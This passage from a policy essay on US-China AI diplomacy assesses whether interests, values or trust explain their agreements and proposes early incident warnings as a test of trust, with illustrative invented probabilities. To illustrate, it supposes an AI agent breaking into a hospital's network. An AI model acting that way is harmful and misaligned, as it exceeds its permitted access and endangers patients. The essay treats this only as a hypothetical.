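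Permanent staff would be an early sign that the new channel might last longer than the Geneva channel. Triolo suggests that technical specialists could run it from existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. A channel that depends on a few senior officials could end when they leave, much as the Geneva channel did not outlast an administration.

### What each basis explains

Common interests explain most of what the two governments have agreed. Neither gains if terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, or if one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. Interests also explain what the Americans left out of the talks, because Washington sees its lead in chips as an advantage over China. They explain the timing less well, because the official talks had lapsed by 2025 even though both countries still had much the same interest in avoiding accidents.

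The agreements between the United States and China are evidence that states can cooperate on AI without shared values. States may still need shared values to make promises that require real sacrifice, which Washington and Beijing have not yet made to each other. Shared values also do not seem to decide whom Washington works with. The partners in its November declaration on supply chains included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

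The two peoples don't need a shared identity to explain these agreements. The closest thing to a community is a small group of experts, whose dialogue at Tsinghua has also built on the Lima statement. These experts can help the governments understand each other's terms, but officials still have to decide whether to use them.

The two presidents have also tried to present their relationship as personal. At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Even if he meant it, this would be trust in one man, who has two years left in office. Democrats take over Congress in January, and many of them want tighter controls on chips.

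The two governments show little sign of trusting each other. Bessent said that they should have no illusions about their differences, and he called Chinese models dangerous in the same interview in which he praised the understanding on military decisions. A government certain that the other would cheat could still have signed everything announced so far, because agreeing to talk does not make either government's interests depend on what the other does. If China stopped answering, the United States would lose little more than time.

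The agreements are bilateral, nonbinding and easy to leave, which fits Rathbun's theory. But a theory based on interests would predict much the same agreements between close rivals, so this case cannot show which theory is right.

### What would show trust

The clearest sign of trust would be if one government promptly warned the other about an embarrassing incident that the other had not discovered. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, and Washington told Beijing within three days, before anyone in China had noticed. (New York's AI law gives developers about as long to report an incident.) Washington would be relying on Beijing not to use the warning for propaganda or as an excuse to retaliate.

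The timing matters because a government that had planned the intrusion would want to keep it secret for as long as possible. Once the Chinese had found it, both an honest government and a hostile one would call it an accident. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that Washington is trustworthy at 20%:

| What Beijing receives | Trustworthy governments that would send it | Untrustworthy governments that would send it | Beijing's new estimate |
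|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before discovery | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| An explanation after discovery | 90% | 80% | 22% |

The percentages are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

Washington would also learn from Beijing's response. If Beijing kept the warning private, helped trace the agent's actions and later reported an incident of its own, Washington would have some reason to send the next warning sooner. If Beijing published the warning to embarrass the United States, Washington would probably wait next time until someone else had found the problem.

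A warning sent during the chip dispute would be stronger evidence than one sent when relations were good, because the sender would have more reason to keep quiet. Smaller steps, such as agreeing on a list of reportable incidents or testing the channel with an exercise, would also show that the two governments were serious about communicating, but a government could take all of them and still hide its first serious incident.
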